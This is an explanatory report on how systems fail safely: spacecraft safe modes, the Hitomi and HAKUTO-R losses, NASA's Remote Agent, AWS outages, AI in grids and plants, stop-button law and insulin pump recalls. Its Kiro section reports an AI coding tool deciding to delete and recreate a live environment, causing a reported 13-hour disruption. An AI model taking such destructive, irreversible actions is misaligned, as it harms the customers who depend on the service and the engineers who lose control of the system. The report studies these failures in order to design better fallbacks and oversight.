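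1. Switch to the spare sun sensor, gyroscope unit, control processor and thrusters.
2. Use the thrusters to slow any rotation faster than 0.08 degrees per second.
3. Turn about each axis in turn until the sun sensor finds the Sun.
4. Point the solar panels at the Sun, rotate slowly, and wait for commands from the ground.

None of these steps requires a diagnosis, so safe mode can work even against faults that the designers never imagined.

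Safe mode suits the long cruise between planets because a pause then does little harm. The probe New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its closest approach to Pluto, after a timing problem in a sequence of commands. It lost some data, but this had little effect on the mission. The same pause during the flyby would have ruined observations the probe had travelled nine years to make.

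A spacecraft cannot wait in a safe state while landing, because gravity keeps pulling it down. Entering orbit around a planet poses a similar problem, because the probe has to fire its engine at the right place for long enough. If safe mode stops the engine halfway, the probe may fly past and never return. Engineers can therefore suppress safe mode for one-time manoeuvres like this, as they did for Cassini's arrival at Saturn. A critical failure at that point would have lost most of the mission anyway. During the manoeuvre, the spacecraft has to be fail-operational, with spares that can take over while the engine runs.

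### Hitomi's false rotation

Hitomi broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, reconstructed the events from telemetry and simulations.

The satellite tracked its attitude with a gyroscope unit and a star tracker. The gyroscope unit measured how fast the satellite was turning, but with a small steady error, called a bias, that added up over time. The star tracker measured attitude accurately from the positions of stars. The software compared the two to estimate the bias, then subtracted it from the gyroscope's readings.

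After each turn to a new target, the software restarted this bias estimate with settings that made it react strongly to new data, so that observations could begin sooner. The estimate would jump and then settle as more star tracker readings arrived. On 26 March the star tracker apparently dropped out soon after it started tracking, and the estimate froze at 21.7 degrees per hour. The satellite was pointing steadily at its target, but the software now calculated that it was rotating. The software tried to cancel this false rotation by changing the speed of the reaction wheels, heavy wheels used to turn the satellite, and this made the satellite rotate.

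The star tracker was working again within about four minutes, but the software rejected any reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the difference passed 1 degree in under three minutes, so the software rejected every correct reading from then on.

A sun sensor could have revealed the error, because the solar panels were slowly turning away from the Sun. The designers had left it out of this check because it measured accurately over only 20 degrees, while the satellite could normally point up to 30 degrees from the Sun, and they feared that needless safe modes would interrupt observations. The software calculated the Sun's direction from its own attitude estimate, so it was checking the estimate against itself. The designers had also considered an automatic alarm for repeated rejections of the star tracker, but they left people on the ground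 to watch for these and did not explain the task to them well enough.

Telemetry from three ground-station passes over the next six hours showed the wrong attitude, and two of those passes also showed low power in sunlight, but the rotation continued. Meanwhile, momentum kept building up in the wheels. Electromagnets normally shed it by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but they did not work properly in the wrong attitude. When the wheels reached their limit, the satellite entered the thruster-based safe mode described above.

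The thruster settings were wrong. Hitomi had extended a long boom in late February, which changed its mass distribution, so the thrusters needed new settings. An operator at a support company calculated them with two development tools that had no manual. The operator did not know that some negative numbers from the first tool had to be entered into the second as positive ones. Nobody ran the results through the simulator, and JAXA did not check that anyone had. The satellite received the settings on 28 February, and they did no visible harm until safe mode used them four weeks later.

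Because the signs were wrong, firing the thrusters to slow the satellite made it spin faster. At its original rate, a full turn would have taken more than 16 hours. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees per second, or one turn every 2.4 seconds.

Switching to spare hardware could not have helped, because the spare thrusters also needed correct settings. JAXA points out that a sun sensor with a wider view could have triggered a gentler safe mode, which used the reaction wheels and would have reset the false estimate. The satellite would then never have needed its thrusters. A simple check inside safe mode might also have saved it. If a few seconds of firing speed up the rotation, the computer can stop the thrusters without having to find the wrong sign.

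### HAKUTO-R and the crater rim

HAKUTO-R Mission 1, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on the Moon on 26 April 2023 (Japanese time) after its software rejected a correct altitude reading. ispace (2023) found that the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater. The reading differed from the software's own estimate by more than the allowed limit, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and ignored it for the rest of the descent.

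The lander then completed its planned braking almost perfectly. It was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the ground when its estimated altitude was zero. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

The filter was a fault-tolerance measure meant to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor broke, but it relied on an assumption about the terrain. ispace had changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Ariane 5 failed in a similar way, because nobody had checked its old software against the trajectory it flew.

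On both Hitomi and HAKUTO-R, the software kept its estimate when a sensor reading conflicted with it. That is sensible for a single wild reading, and Hitomi's designers chose the rule partly because the star tracker sometimes produced noise. But random noise doesn't usually make readings jump once and then change smoothly for minutes, as they would if the sensor were right and the estimate wrong. A filter could therefore reject conflicting readings for a few seconds and then reassess them.

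When the software reconsiders, it should not always accept the sensor's reading, because a damaged rangefinder can also report a steady wrong value. The software needs a third source that is independent of the other two, such as Hitomi's sun sensor or a terrain map that shows cliffs along a lander's path.

### How Remote Agent inferred faults

A limit check links one symptom to a response that engineers chose in advance. In May 1999, NASA tried a more ambitious approach on the probe Deep Space 1. A program called Remote Agent controlled part of the spacecraft, planned its own activities and diagnosed faults. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues describe the program's three main parts in *Remote Agent Experiment*. A planner turned goals, such as photographing certain asteroids, into a schedule, an executive turned the schedule into commands, and Livingstone worked out what state the hardware was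 in.

Livingstone used a model of each component, written by engineers, that listed the component's normal and faulty modes and the outwardly observable behavior expected in each. A valve, for example, could be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. The model for Deep Space 1 included 12 power switches, each with its own position sensor, and eight thruster valves.

The model used rough categories instead of exact numbers, so other software first converted each measurement to a category. A current of 0.3 amps, for example, became "not zero". Livingstone then searched for the most likely combination of modes that fitted both these observations and the commands the executive had sent.

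Suppose the executive commands a camera to switch off. Afterwards, the switch's position sensor still reads "on", and another sensor detects current flowing to the camera. The table lists four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Position sensor should read | Current should be | Fits the readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | off | zero | no |
| The switch worked, but its position sensor is stuck | on | zero | no |
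| The switch is stuck on | on | not zero | yes |
| The switch worked, but both sensors are faulty | on | any value | yes |

The readings could mean a stuck switch or two broken sensors. If faults are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the stuck switch is a thousand times more likely. If the current had been zero, a stuck position sensor would have been the best explanation, and the executive could have continued as planned. A limit check on the position sensor alone could not distinguish these cases.

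Every component could also have an "unknown" fault, which was consistent with any behaviour. Livingstone could therefore identify a component as faulty even if nobody had foreseen how it would fail, although a model is of little help in repairing an unknown fault.

Livingstone also used the same model for recovery, searching for the least demanding commands that would restore what the plan needed. Local repairs can do damage elsewhere, as Beresheet's controllers discovered when they restarted a sensor. On Deep Space 1, one electronics board controlled the motors that pointed both the engine and the solar panels. Resetting the board to fix the engine's motors would briefly interrupt control of the panels, so the recovery had to account for everything else the spacecraft was doing.

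Bernard and colleagues report that Livingstone's search is guaranteed to cover every possibility in its model. It cannot find an explanation that the model leaves out, so if engineers had given such a program a model of HAKUTO-R in which the ground was always fairly smooth, it would probably have blamed the altitude sensor too. The 1999 version also kept only one diagnosis at a time. According to Tech Briefs, its successor, Livingstone2, tracks several, so it can return to a less likely explanation if later readings support it.

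### Simulated failures and a real deadlock

The Remote Agent experiment began on Monday 17 May 1999. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the failures were simulated, but the program received the same signals as it would from real ones. In the first, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. The executive could not turn the camera off and no repair was possible, so its plan failed and the planner produced a new one that left the camera on. Other faults could be repaired without changing the schedule.

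At about 7 am on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to stop thrusting as planned. Most of the program still seemed to be working properly, and the spacecraft was in no danger. Engineers retrieved diagnostic data and then stopped the experiment at 4:10 pm, according to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space*.

The cause was a race condition, an error that depends on which of two events happens first. Two parts of the executive ran at the same time, and the programmers had forgotten a safeguard to keep them from interfering with each other. If the wrong one got ahead, each ended up waiting for a signal from the other, and neither could continue. The error had never occurred on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities.

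The team wrote a correction, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough to trust. Instead, the team prepared a procedure in case the bug recurred and ran a new six-hour test on Friday with the bug still in place. The bug did not recur. This was a reasonable use of a restart, because a fault that needs rare timing is unlikely to recur in a short second run, while the correction might have introduced a fault that occurred every time.

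SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* reports that Friday's test included three more simulated failures, each of which needed a different kind of response. They were probably the ones left over from the original test plans: a failed sensor, a communication failure on the data bus and a thruster valve stuck closed. A real problem also occurred when supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's startup. Remote Agent's record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched reality, but the mismatch was harmless.

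Nayak and colleagues report that the experiment met all the objectives they had set, which included diagnosing simulated faults that the team had modelled in advance. However, the program could not diagnose the two real problems that occurred that week. In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, one of the scientists says that the program had supplied "a list of possible reasons for the bug". That information clearly helped, but people had to find the missing safeguard because Livingstone's model described switches and thrusters, not the executive's own code.

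The fallback was much simpler than Remote Agent itself. Either the ground team or the spacecraft's conventional fault protection could disable the whole program with a single command. A small separate program, written as ordinary flight software, carried all messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft and could cut them off immediately. Nayak and colleagues say this control was important in persuading the project to allow the experiment.

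Testing was slow, even though engineers could read every rule in the model. The team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months, mostly on cheap simulators, because one of the most realistic test computers allowed only ten tests in four weeks. As the flight approached, the review board rejected more and more corrections, including six of the last ten, because each would have needed its own round of tests.

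### Learned controllers and language models in space

Engineers can't inspect a learned controller as a list of rules, so the limits around it have to provide more of the safety. *LeLaR* (2025) describes a learned controller that controlled the orientation of InnoCube, a small German satellite launched in January 2025. The developers trained it entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. They then had to test whether it worked on a real satellite, whose mass and motors never match a simulation exactly.

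On 30 October 2025, during a nine-minute pass, an AI controller turned the InnoCube satellite to a target attitude that people had specified. The AI decided only how to drive the reaction wheels. The University of Würzburg reports that the controller also reached the desired attitude in later tests.

To limit the possible damage, the University of Würzburg planned before launch to run the AI only after InnoCube had completed its primary objectives. Reaction wheels also have a limited capacity, so they cannot keep speeding up a satellite the way Hitomi's thrusters did. A conventional controller is an obvious backup for this task, and a monitor could switch to it whenever the satellite turned too fast. A few successful manoeuvres show that training in simulation can carry over to orbit, but they provide little evidence about rare failures.

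Mars rovers make some of their own driving decisions because of the signal delay. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, notes that Curiosity and Perseverance use cameras and onboard hazard assessment to cross rough ground. Mistakes by such software are less dangerous on a rover because it can usually stop and wait. If a language model on Earth proposes the route, engineers can test it in a simulator before they send it, and the rover's own hazard checks still apply during the drive. On a crewed space station, an astronaut can reach a robot and switch it off.

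Running a large model on a spacecraft creates more ordinary problems. Li and colleagues describe a satellite case in which heat limits interrupted a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). With no air to carry heat away, a satellite can cool its processors only by radiating heat into space, so it may have to stop a long computation partway through. It then has to save the model's progress and restore it later, which involves the same checkpointing problems as on Earth. Li and colleagues expect near-term systems to keep a fallback on the ground, where power and cooling are plentiful.

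### What an anomaly detector may do after an alarm

Engineers can also train a program on a spacecraft's past telemetry so that it raises an alarm when new data looks unusual. It may detect patterns that no single limit check would catch, such as a motor that draws slightly more current than it should at a given temperature. But unusual data does not always mean a fault. A detector trained on smoother terrain would probably have raised an alarm when HAKUTO-R passed over the crater rim, even though the sensor was working.

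How much a false alarm matters therefore depends on what the detector can do next. Suppose it checks the telemetry once a minute and raises a false alarm in 1 check out of 10,000, or about 53 times a year. If each alarm sends a message that takes an engineer an hour to review, the reviews take about 53 hours a year. If each alarm instead triggers a safe mode that takes two days to leave, the spacecraft loses about 105 days of observations a year.

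| Response to an alarm | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|
| Save more detailed data and tell the ground | some storage and an engineer's time |
| Switch to a spare | a short interruption, and some risk from the switch itself |
| Enter safe mode | days of lost observations, or the mission during a landing |
| Ignore a sensor | possibly the mission, if the sensor was right |

The first response suits a little-tested detector. The others need stronger evidence, such as a second, independent measurement or a diagnosis that explains all the readings. Ignoring a sensor led to the loss of HAKUTO-R, even though it looks like the mildest response because nothing on the spacecraft visibly changes.

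Hitomi shows the risk of relying on alarms that only inform people. Its star trackers had briefly lost tracking 15 times since launch, and the operations team knew about such events. The team had postponed adjusting the star tracker's settings until after 26 March, and JAXA found that the team had made no substantive report to its safety staff. A learned detector would have had less than six weeks of data from a satellite still being tested, and its alarm would have alerted the team to a problem they already knew about. An alarm sent to the ground needs a named person to act on it and a deadline, after which the spacecraft takes a safe action that engineers have already tested.

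## What happens when an agent runs infrastructure that cannot be stopped?

A spacecraft in safe mode can turn off its instruments and wait for help. A power grid can't shut down in the same way, because cutting off its customers is the failure that its engineers are trying to prevent. Water systems and cloud services, the computing and storage that banks, shops and hospitals rent from companies such as Amazon, also have to keep running during repairs. All of these systems need to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working when a part fails.

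### How a grid keeps working after a fault

Electricity supply must match demand at every moment. If a power station suddenly stops, the remaining generators slow down slightly, so operators keep some of them below full output, ready to make up the loss within seconds. Lines need spare capacity for the same reason. Grid planners commonly follow the *N−1 rule*, which requires the grid to keep supplying everyone after losing any one major component.

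*Protective relays* disconnect the broken part. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line, and if it detects a short circuit, it opens a circuit breaker, typically within about a tenth of a second. It doesn't wait for a control room. This protects the line, but whether customers notice depends on the other lines. Suppose three lines share a city's supply equally and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW):

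| Load on each line | Load on the other two if one fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | 90 MW | The city keeps its power |
| 80 MW | 120 MW | Both overload, their relays disconnect them, and the city goes dark |

In the second case, the relays black out the city even though each one works as designed. A line can often carry a moderate overload for some minutes before it overheats, which may give operators time to isolate part of the network. If they cut off 40 of the 240 MW of demand, the two remaining lines can carry the rest, and a sixth of the city loses power instead of all of it. Grids also have relays that shed load automatically when supply falls too far short of demand.

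Water utilities use valves to isolate sections, for example around a burst pipe, and a full storage tank can supply a district for hours in the meantime. If the control system fails, crews can drive out and turn valves or close breakers by hand. This needs no software, but it is slow and requires enough people who still know how to do it.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Cloud companies also rely on spares and isolated sections, and they automate most of the switching between them. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this automation caused an outage at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The outage began in the Northern Virginia region at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about 14½ hours. The software at fault was conventional automation, so the case is a useful baseline for agents.

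Many AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to list, and another, the Enactor, applies it. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so that the others can carry on if one stops. That night two of them collided:

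1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's main regional address with its outdated one.
4. The second Enactor then cleaned up very old plans. It deleted the one that the slow Enactor had just applied, and with it every address for DynamoDB's main entry in the region.

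The active plan no longer existed, and this inconsistency prevented any Enactor from applying a new one. Operators had to correct the record by hand.

Running three Enactors protects against one of them stopping, but it also made this failure possible, because a single Enactor would have had no other to conflict with. The underlying mistake was relying on an outdated check. A safer design would compare the plans again when writing and reject the older one. Language agents need this protection at least as much, because an agent may read a system's state, spend several minutes deciding what to do, and then act on information that another agent has made obsolete.

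Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes, and customers could connect to DynamoDB again in just under three hours. Knock-on effects extended the outage by about 11 hours. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, kept existing servers running throughout but could not start new ones. Its management software must hold a "lease" on each physical machine, and many leases had expired because checking them required DynamoDB. When the database returned, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out, and every timeout added another attempt to the queue.

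AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies, then limited incoming requests and restarted selected management machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back about 75 minutes later. The restart probably worked because the queues themselves were the problem and the engineers had reduced the load that would have refilled them.

False alarms then took healthy equipment out of service. New servers failed health checks because they started up before their network settings arrived. An automatic failover responded by removing capacity from load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. Engineers restored the capacity by switching the failover off. AWS says it will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way. A similar limit would suit an agent that can take equipment out of service, because it reduces the damage from a wrong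 diagnosis even if the error goes undetected.

Two smaller failures show how isolation and failover can go wrong. Some customers of Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half because the software called a login service in Northern Virginia. The customer support website moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account data then began to return invalid answers, which locked out legitimate users. The designers had arranged to bypass that system if its responses failed, but not if they contained wrong data.

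An agent might have helped the engineers work out a recovery procedure, since nobody had written one. But it would have had to run somewhere that didn't depend on the broken services. AWS's engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could finish the recovery.

### Kiro and the December disruption

Two months later, a much smaller AWS disruption reportedly did involve an agent. According to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard and based on people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system used by customers. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It identified the system as Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also called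 the newspaper's claim of a second such event "entirely false".

Much of this dispute is about how far to trace the causes. Amazon's explanation ends with the access controls, while the press account also covers what the agent did with its access. Examining the permissions, the agent's decision and the recovery separately is more informative.

| | Press account | Amazon's statement |
|---|---|---|
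| Permissions | The tool had the engineers' own permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change | A role was misconfigured |
| Decision | The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment | Does not discuss it |
| Recovery | 13 hours | "Brief", with no duration |

The accounts largely agree about permissions. The Decoder, which summarises the Financial Times on this point, notes that AWS made peer review mandatory for production access only after the incident, and says this fits poorly with blaming the user. The later change suggests that the error had been too easy to make, but it doesn't show that the AI was at fault, because an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment.

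Amazon is therefore right that any developer tool could have had this access problem, but access only explains why the deletion was possible. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal step in some cloud work. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested four prototype agents on changing a virtual machine's type, which meant destroying the machine and creating a new one. The best used Terraform, a tool that takes a description of the desired result and handles the replacement itself. The other three had to manage each step, and they failed when they tried to save a copy of the old machine. All four used models from the GPT-4 generation, so their success rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform, but saving a copy before destroying anything is still the most important step. Nobody has published what Kiro knew about the environment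 or whether it had checked that it could rebuild it, so outsiders can't judge whether the decision was reasonable.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon objects even to the word "outage". If the press figure is right, one approved change deleted an environment that took 13 hours to restore. Rollback could have helped only if it covered that environment. A rule against agents or engineers deleting anything without a recent copy could also have helped, provided the copy could restore the service quickly.

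A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that this reference was deleted before staff met to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. The deletion is a reason to want the full incident reports, but it does not show that AI caused the incidents.

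### What AI may control in grids and plants

In a power station or waterworks, the equivalent of Kiro's access would be permission to operate pumps and breakers. Engineers call the computers that control such equipment *operational technology*. The main official advice on using AI there is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries in all. It describes established and potential uses at each level of a plant:

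| Level | Uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| Control room and site supervision | Early signs of equipment faults, maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows and analysis, often on data exported from the plant |

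AI is already used close to the machinery, but it is mostly narrow predictive software. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible information.

Their worked example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. If it is wrong, the plant may replace a part too early, and people have weeks to question the forecast. For AI that directly influences control, the agencies are more cautious, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They advise owners to:

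- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop
- keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation
- set thresholds of performance and safety below which the plant stops using the AI
- plan in advance how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails
- log the AI under an identity of its own, distinct from any user's

The last item would make an investigation like the one into Kiro easier, because an agent acting under an engineer's identity can leave the same records as the engineer.

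A protective relay has to act within a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a human operator to replace it. A sensible division of labour would have AI suggest the next day's schedule of power stations, an operator approve it, and conventional relays disconnect faulty lines regardless of the schedule.

The fallback also has to suit how the plant runs with AI. Suppose an AI system can rearrange power flows within a minute of a line failing. Operators might then feel safe loading the three lines from the earlier example to 80 MW each, because the AI would relieve the overload in time. If the AI becomes unavailable, the person who takes over also has to bring the lines back down to about 60 MW each before one of them fails. An operator who has relied on the AI for years may also be out of practice, a risk that the agencies recognise.

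All this advice is voluntary, and agents seem to be spreading beyond what officials recommend. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre published jointly with agencies from four other countries, reports that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and "support mission-critical capabilities". Yet the centre's summary of the guidance advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

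Public descriptions of grid control rooms are closer to the official advice. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, based on a session with California's grid operator and two research organisations, presents AI as a way to condense data for operators, not to replace them. Choi's slides on eGridGPT, a language-model assistant, likewise describe it as guiding operators, though they also list automating repetitive tasks. OATI sells such software and Choi's slides present a laboratory's own tools, so both are better evidence of what developers intend than of what every control room allows. Al-Refai and colleagues found that research on agents in power systems and three other engineering fields makes limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring. A grid operator who wanted to give an agent direct control would therefore have little established evidence to rely on.

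### The outages of November 2026

When several large systems failed within days of each other in November 2026, many people asked whether AI agents were responsible. The Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s not fine’* lists disruptions to Microsoft email, American air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and an internal network of the National Security Agency. No public evidence tied any of the failures to an agent, and most of the organisations gave ordinary explanations. Microsoft blamed a latent defect that overwhelmed its servers under certain loads, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, Apple blamed an internal update, and the National Security Agency blamed routine maintenance.

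The explanation for the air traffic failure was the least settled. Officials pointed to a data overload and a newly installed router, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said a new AI tool had played no role. Four days after the flights stopped, he also said the root cause was still unclear. Officials could rule out the tool before finding the cause if, for example, it had never been connected to the failed system, but the public had no way to check.

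T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the newspaper that so many failures at once were "statistically improbable" as coincidence and suggested a shared cause, such as a vendor, an update or AI. Whether they were improbable depends on how often such failures normally happen. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Rob Karas, a CISA official whose team compared the outages with the previous 52 weeks, said they were up only a little. This comparison weakens Marlin's argument, but it doesn't show that the week was ordinary for the public, because a count treats a nationwide halt to flights the same as a minor fault. Reporters are also more likely to cover a failure when it follows a dramatic one.

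AI may have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner argued that it now finds security flaws so quickly that organisations are under strain from having to patch many systems at once. Hurried changes can cause outages, as CrowdStrike's faulty data file did in 2024, but nobody had shown that AI-discovered flaws prompted the changes that failed in November. Even if they did, the remedy would be to release updates more gradually, not to restrict agents.

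### A legal duty to work without AI

A plant that depends on an AI model can also lose it when the model is working correctly. Perez (2026) reports in *The Law of Stop* that the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned in stages until 1 July. Any service that relied on those models would have lost every copy of its agent at once in a common-cause failure.

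Laws on AI focus more on stopping a system than on what happens next. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". Halting an AI system that balances a power grid is safe only if something else takes over the balancing. The stop requirement therefore implies a fallback in such cases, but it doesn't specify who must provide one or how good it must be.

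Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require redundancy in every case. It also concerns the AI system, not the service that people receive. Two copies of the same model in different data centres would ordinarily count as redundancy, but both would become unavailable if the supplier withdrew the model.

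Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. He proposes one layer of reforms to ensure that people can stop a dangerous system, and a second to provide safeguards if the stop fails, including redundancy and fallbacks that work without AI.

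The strongest case for such fallbacks is that without them, a utility may be unable to use its stop button. If disconnecting a faulty agent would also cut off a city's water, managers will hesitate, and the agent will keep running while they argue. With a fallback in place, stopping the agent does much less harm.

To turn this into an enforceable duty, a regulator would have to define the minimum service. For a water utility, it might be safe drinking water at normal pressure for 72 hours of average demand, with every AI system disconnected. If the standard is too low, hospitals may go without water. If it is as high as normal service, the utility has to maintain two complete systems, which a small town may not be able to afford.

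Requiring a backup that works without AI is also not enough. AI did not cause the October AWS outage, and a conventional backup that runs in the same cloud region as the agent could fail along with it. The duty should therefore require the backup to be as independent as practical of the agent's suppliers, networks and data. It should also require regular tests in which staff disconnect the AI and run the plant. These tests can reveal problems that a written plan will not, such as a valve that has rusted in place or the retirement of the only person who knew how to start the old pumps.

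## How do medical devices and clinical AI fail safely?

Like a water supply, an automated insulin pump has to keep working after a part fails, without delivering too much or too little insulin. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Without it they can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. An overdose, which the backup in the simulated artificial pancreas guarded against, can make them lose consciousness.

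### From a glucose reading to a dose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a pump a physiologic closed-loop controlled device. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes three parts that these devices share: a sensor that measures something about the patient, an algorithm that compares the measurement with a target and calculates the treatment, and an actuator that delivers it. The guidance also covers ventilators that adjust oxygen and machines that adjust anaesthesia.

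In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading every few minutes. An algorithm predicts how glucose will change and sets the pump's rate, and later readings show the effect.

Delay makes this difficult because insulin keeps working for several hours, so a reading taken soon after a dose shows little of its effect. Suppose one unit eventually lowers a person's glucose by 2 mmol/L, and their glucose is 12 when it should be 6, so the right dose is 3 units. An hour later, glucose has fallen only to 11. An algorithm that did not account for the insulin still at work would deliver another 2.5 units, and the total of 5.5 units would eventually bring glucose down to about 1, which can kill. FDA therefore suggests limiting the total amount delivered, including insulin that has not yet taken effect, as well as the rate of delivery and how fast that rate can change.

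### When the readings stop

A glucose sensor can fall off or lose its radio signal. Suppose this happens at 2 am, when the insulin pump is delivering 2.5 units an hour after a late meal instead of the usual background rate of 1 unit. If the pump kept to 2.5 units until 8 am, it would deliver 9 units more than usual, enough to lower glucose by 18 mmol/L. If it stopped, the user would miss 6 units of background insulin, which they need even while asleep.

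FDA gives a middle course as an example. A device that loses its sensor alerts the user and switches to a *fallback mode*, in which it delivers the drug at a preset level without feedback. For this user, that could be 1 unit an hour. Whether this is safe depends on what glucose was doing when the signal stopped:

| Glucose when the signal stops | If the pump stops | If it delivers the preset rate |
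|---|---|---|
| Falling after exercise | Glucose can recover | Glucose may fall dangerously low |
| Steady | Glucose rises over the next few hours | Glucose probably stays about the same |
| High and rising | Glucose rises faster | Glucose may still rise, but more slowly |

A designer could use the last good readings to choose between the two. If glucose was falling, for example, the pump could pause for half an hour before starting the preset rate. But the readings become less informative over time, so the user eventually has to take over.

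The user may be asleep, though. The FDA asks manufacturers to allow for people's reaction time and to verify that users can do what the fallback mode requires. The device should also report how much drug it has delivered, why it changed mode and how to fix the problem.

Before automatic dosing resumes, the device should ask the user about any treatment given by hand. If the user injected 3 units of insulin at 4 am and the pump has no record of it, the pump may dose again for the same high glucose, much as a restored agent can pay the same invoice twice.

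### An app that drained the pump's battery

In February 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of an iPhone app that displays data from its t:slim X2 insulin pump and offers limited control of it. According to FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the app could crash repeatedly, with the phone's operating system relaunching it each time. The resulting Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery early and stop insulin delivery. By 15 April there were 224 reported injuries and no reported deaths. FDA put the recall, which covered 85,863 devices, in its most serious class.

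On the Spirit rover and the Windows computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed, the restart loop disabled the machine that was restarting, but here a restart loop on the phone disabled the insulin pump. Limiting restarts on the phone might have helped, as might limiting connections to the pump. If the pump had refused most connections once its battery ran low, users would have lost the display on their phones but kept receiving insulin.

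Tandem told customers in late March to install a corrected version. On 9 August it warned that some pumps might still be losing charge after the update, and it released another correction on 20 August. It advised users to take precautions that didn't depend on the software: charging the pump before going to sleep, responding to the first low-battery alert and always carrying backup supplies for delivering insulin.

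### Sensors that read too low

Some faulty Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors kept sending readings, but the readings were too low. The Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT* passes on the FDA's warning that people who relied on such readings for a long time might eat too many carbohydrates, or skip or delay insulin. By 14 November 2025, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault.

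About 3 million glucose sensors were affected, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*. Of the more than 700 injuries then known, about 60 were in the United States, and none of those was fatal. The American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* gives a later count of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths.

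A device can detect a missing signal with a simple timer. A false glucose reading of 4 mmol/L is much harder to detect because it is a possible value. An automated pump that received it would cut insulin, as designed, while the user's real glucose climbed. The fallback mode would not start, and the only alarm might be for low glucose, which would prompt the user to eat sugar.

The injury counts don't show which kind of fault is more dangerous. The app recall had one reported injury for every 383 copies, and the sensor recall had one for roughly every 3,500 sensors. But users replace these sensors about every two weeks, and Abbott's count includes only serious injuries.

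A finger-prick test can reveal a false sensor reading because it measures glucose independently, but users have little reason to do one when nothing looks wrong. The pump could prompt a test when the readings don't fit the insulin it has delivered. If it has withheld insulin for the two hours since the user ate, glucose should be rising, so a sensor that still reads 4 mmol/L is suspect. This check would detect only large, lasting errors, and exercise would sometimes cause a false alarm.

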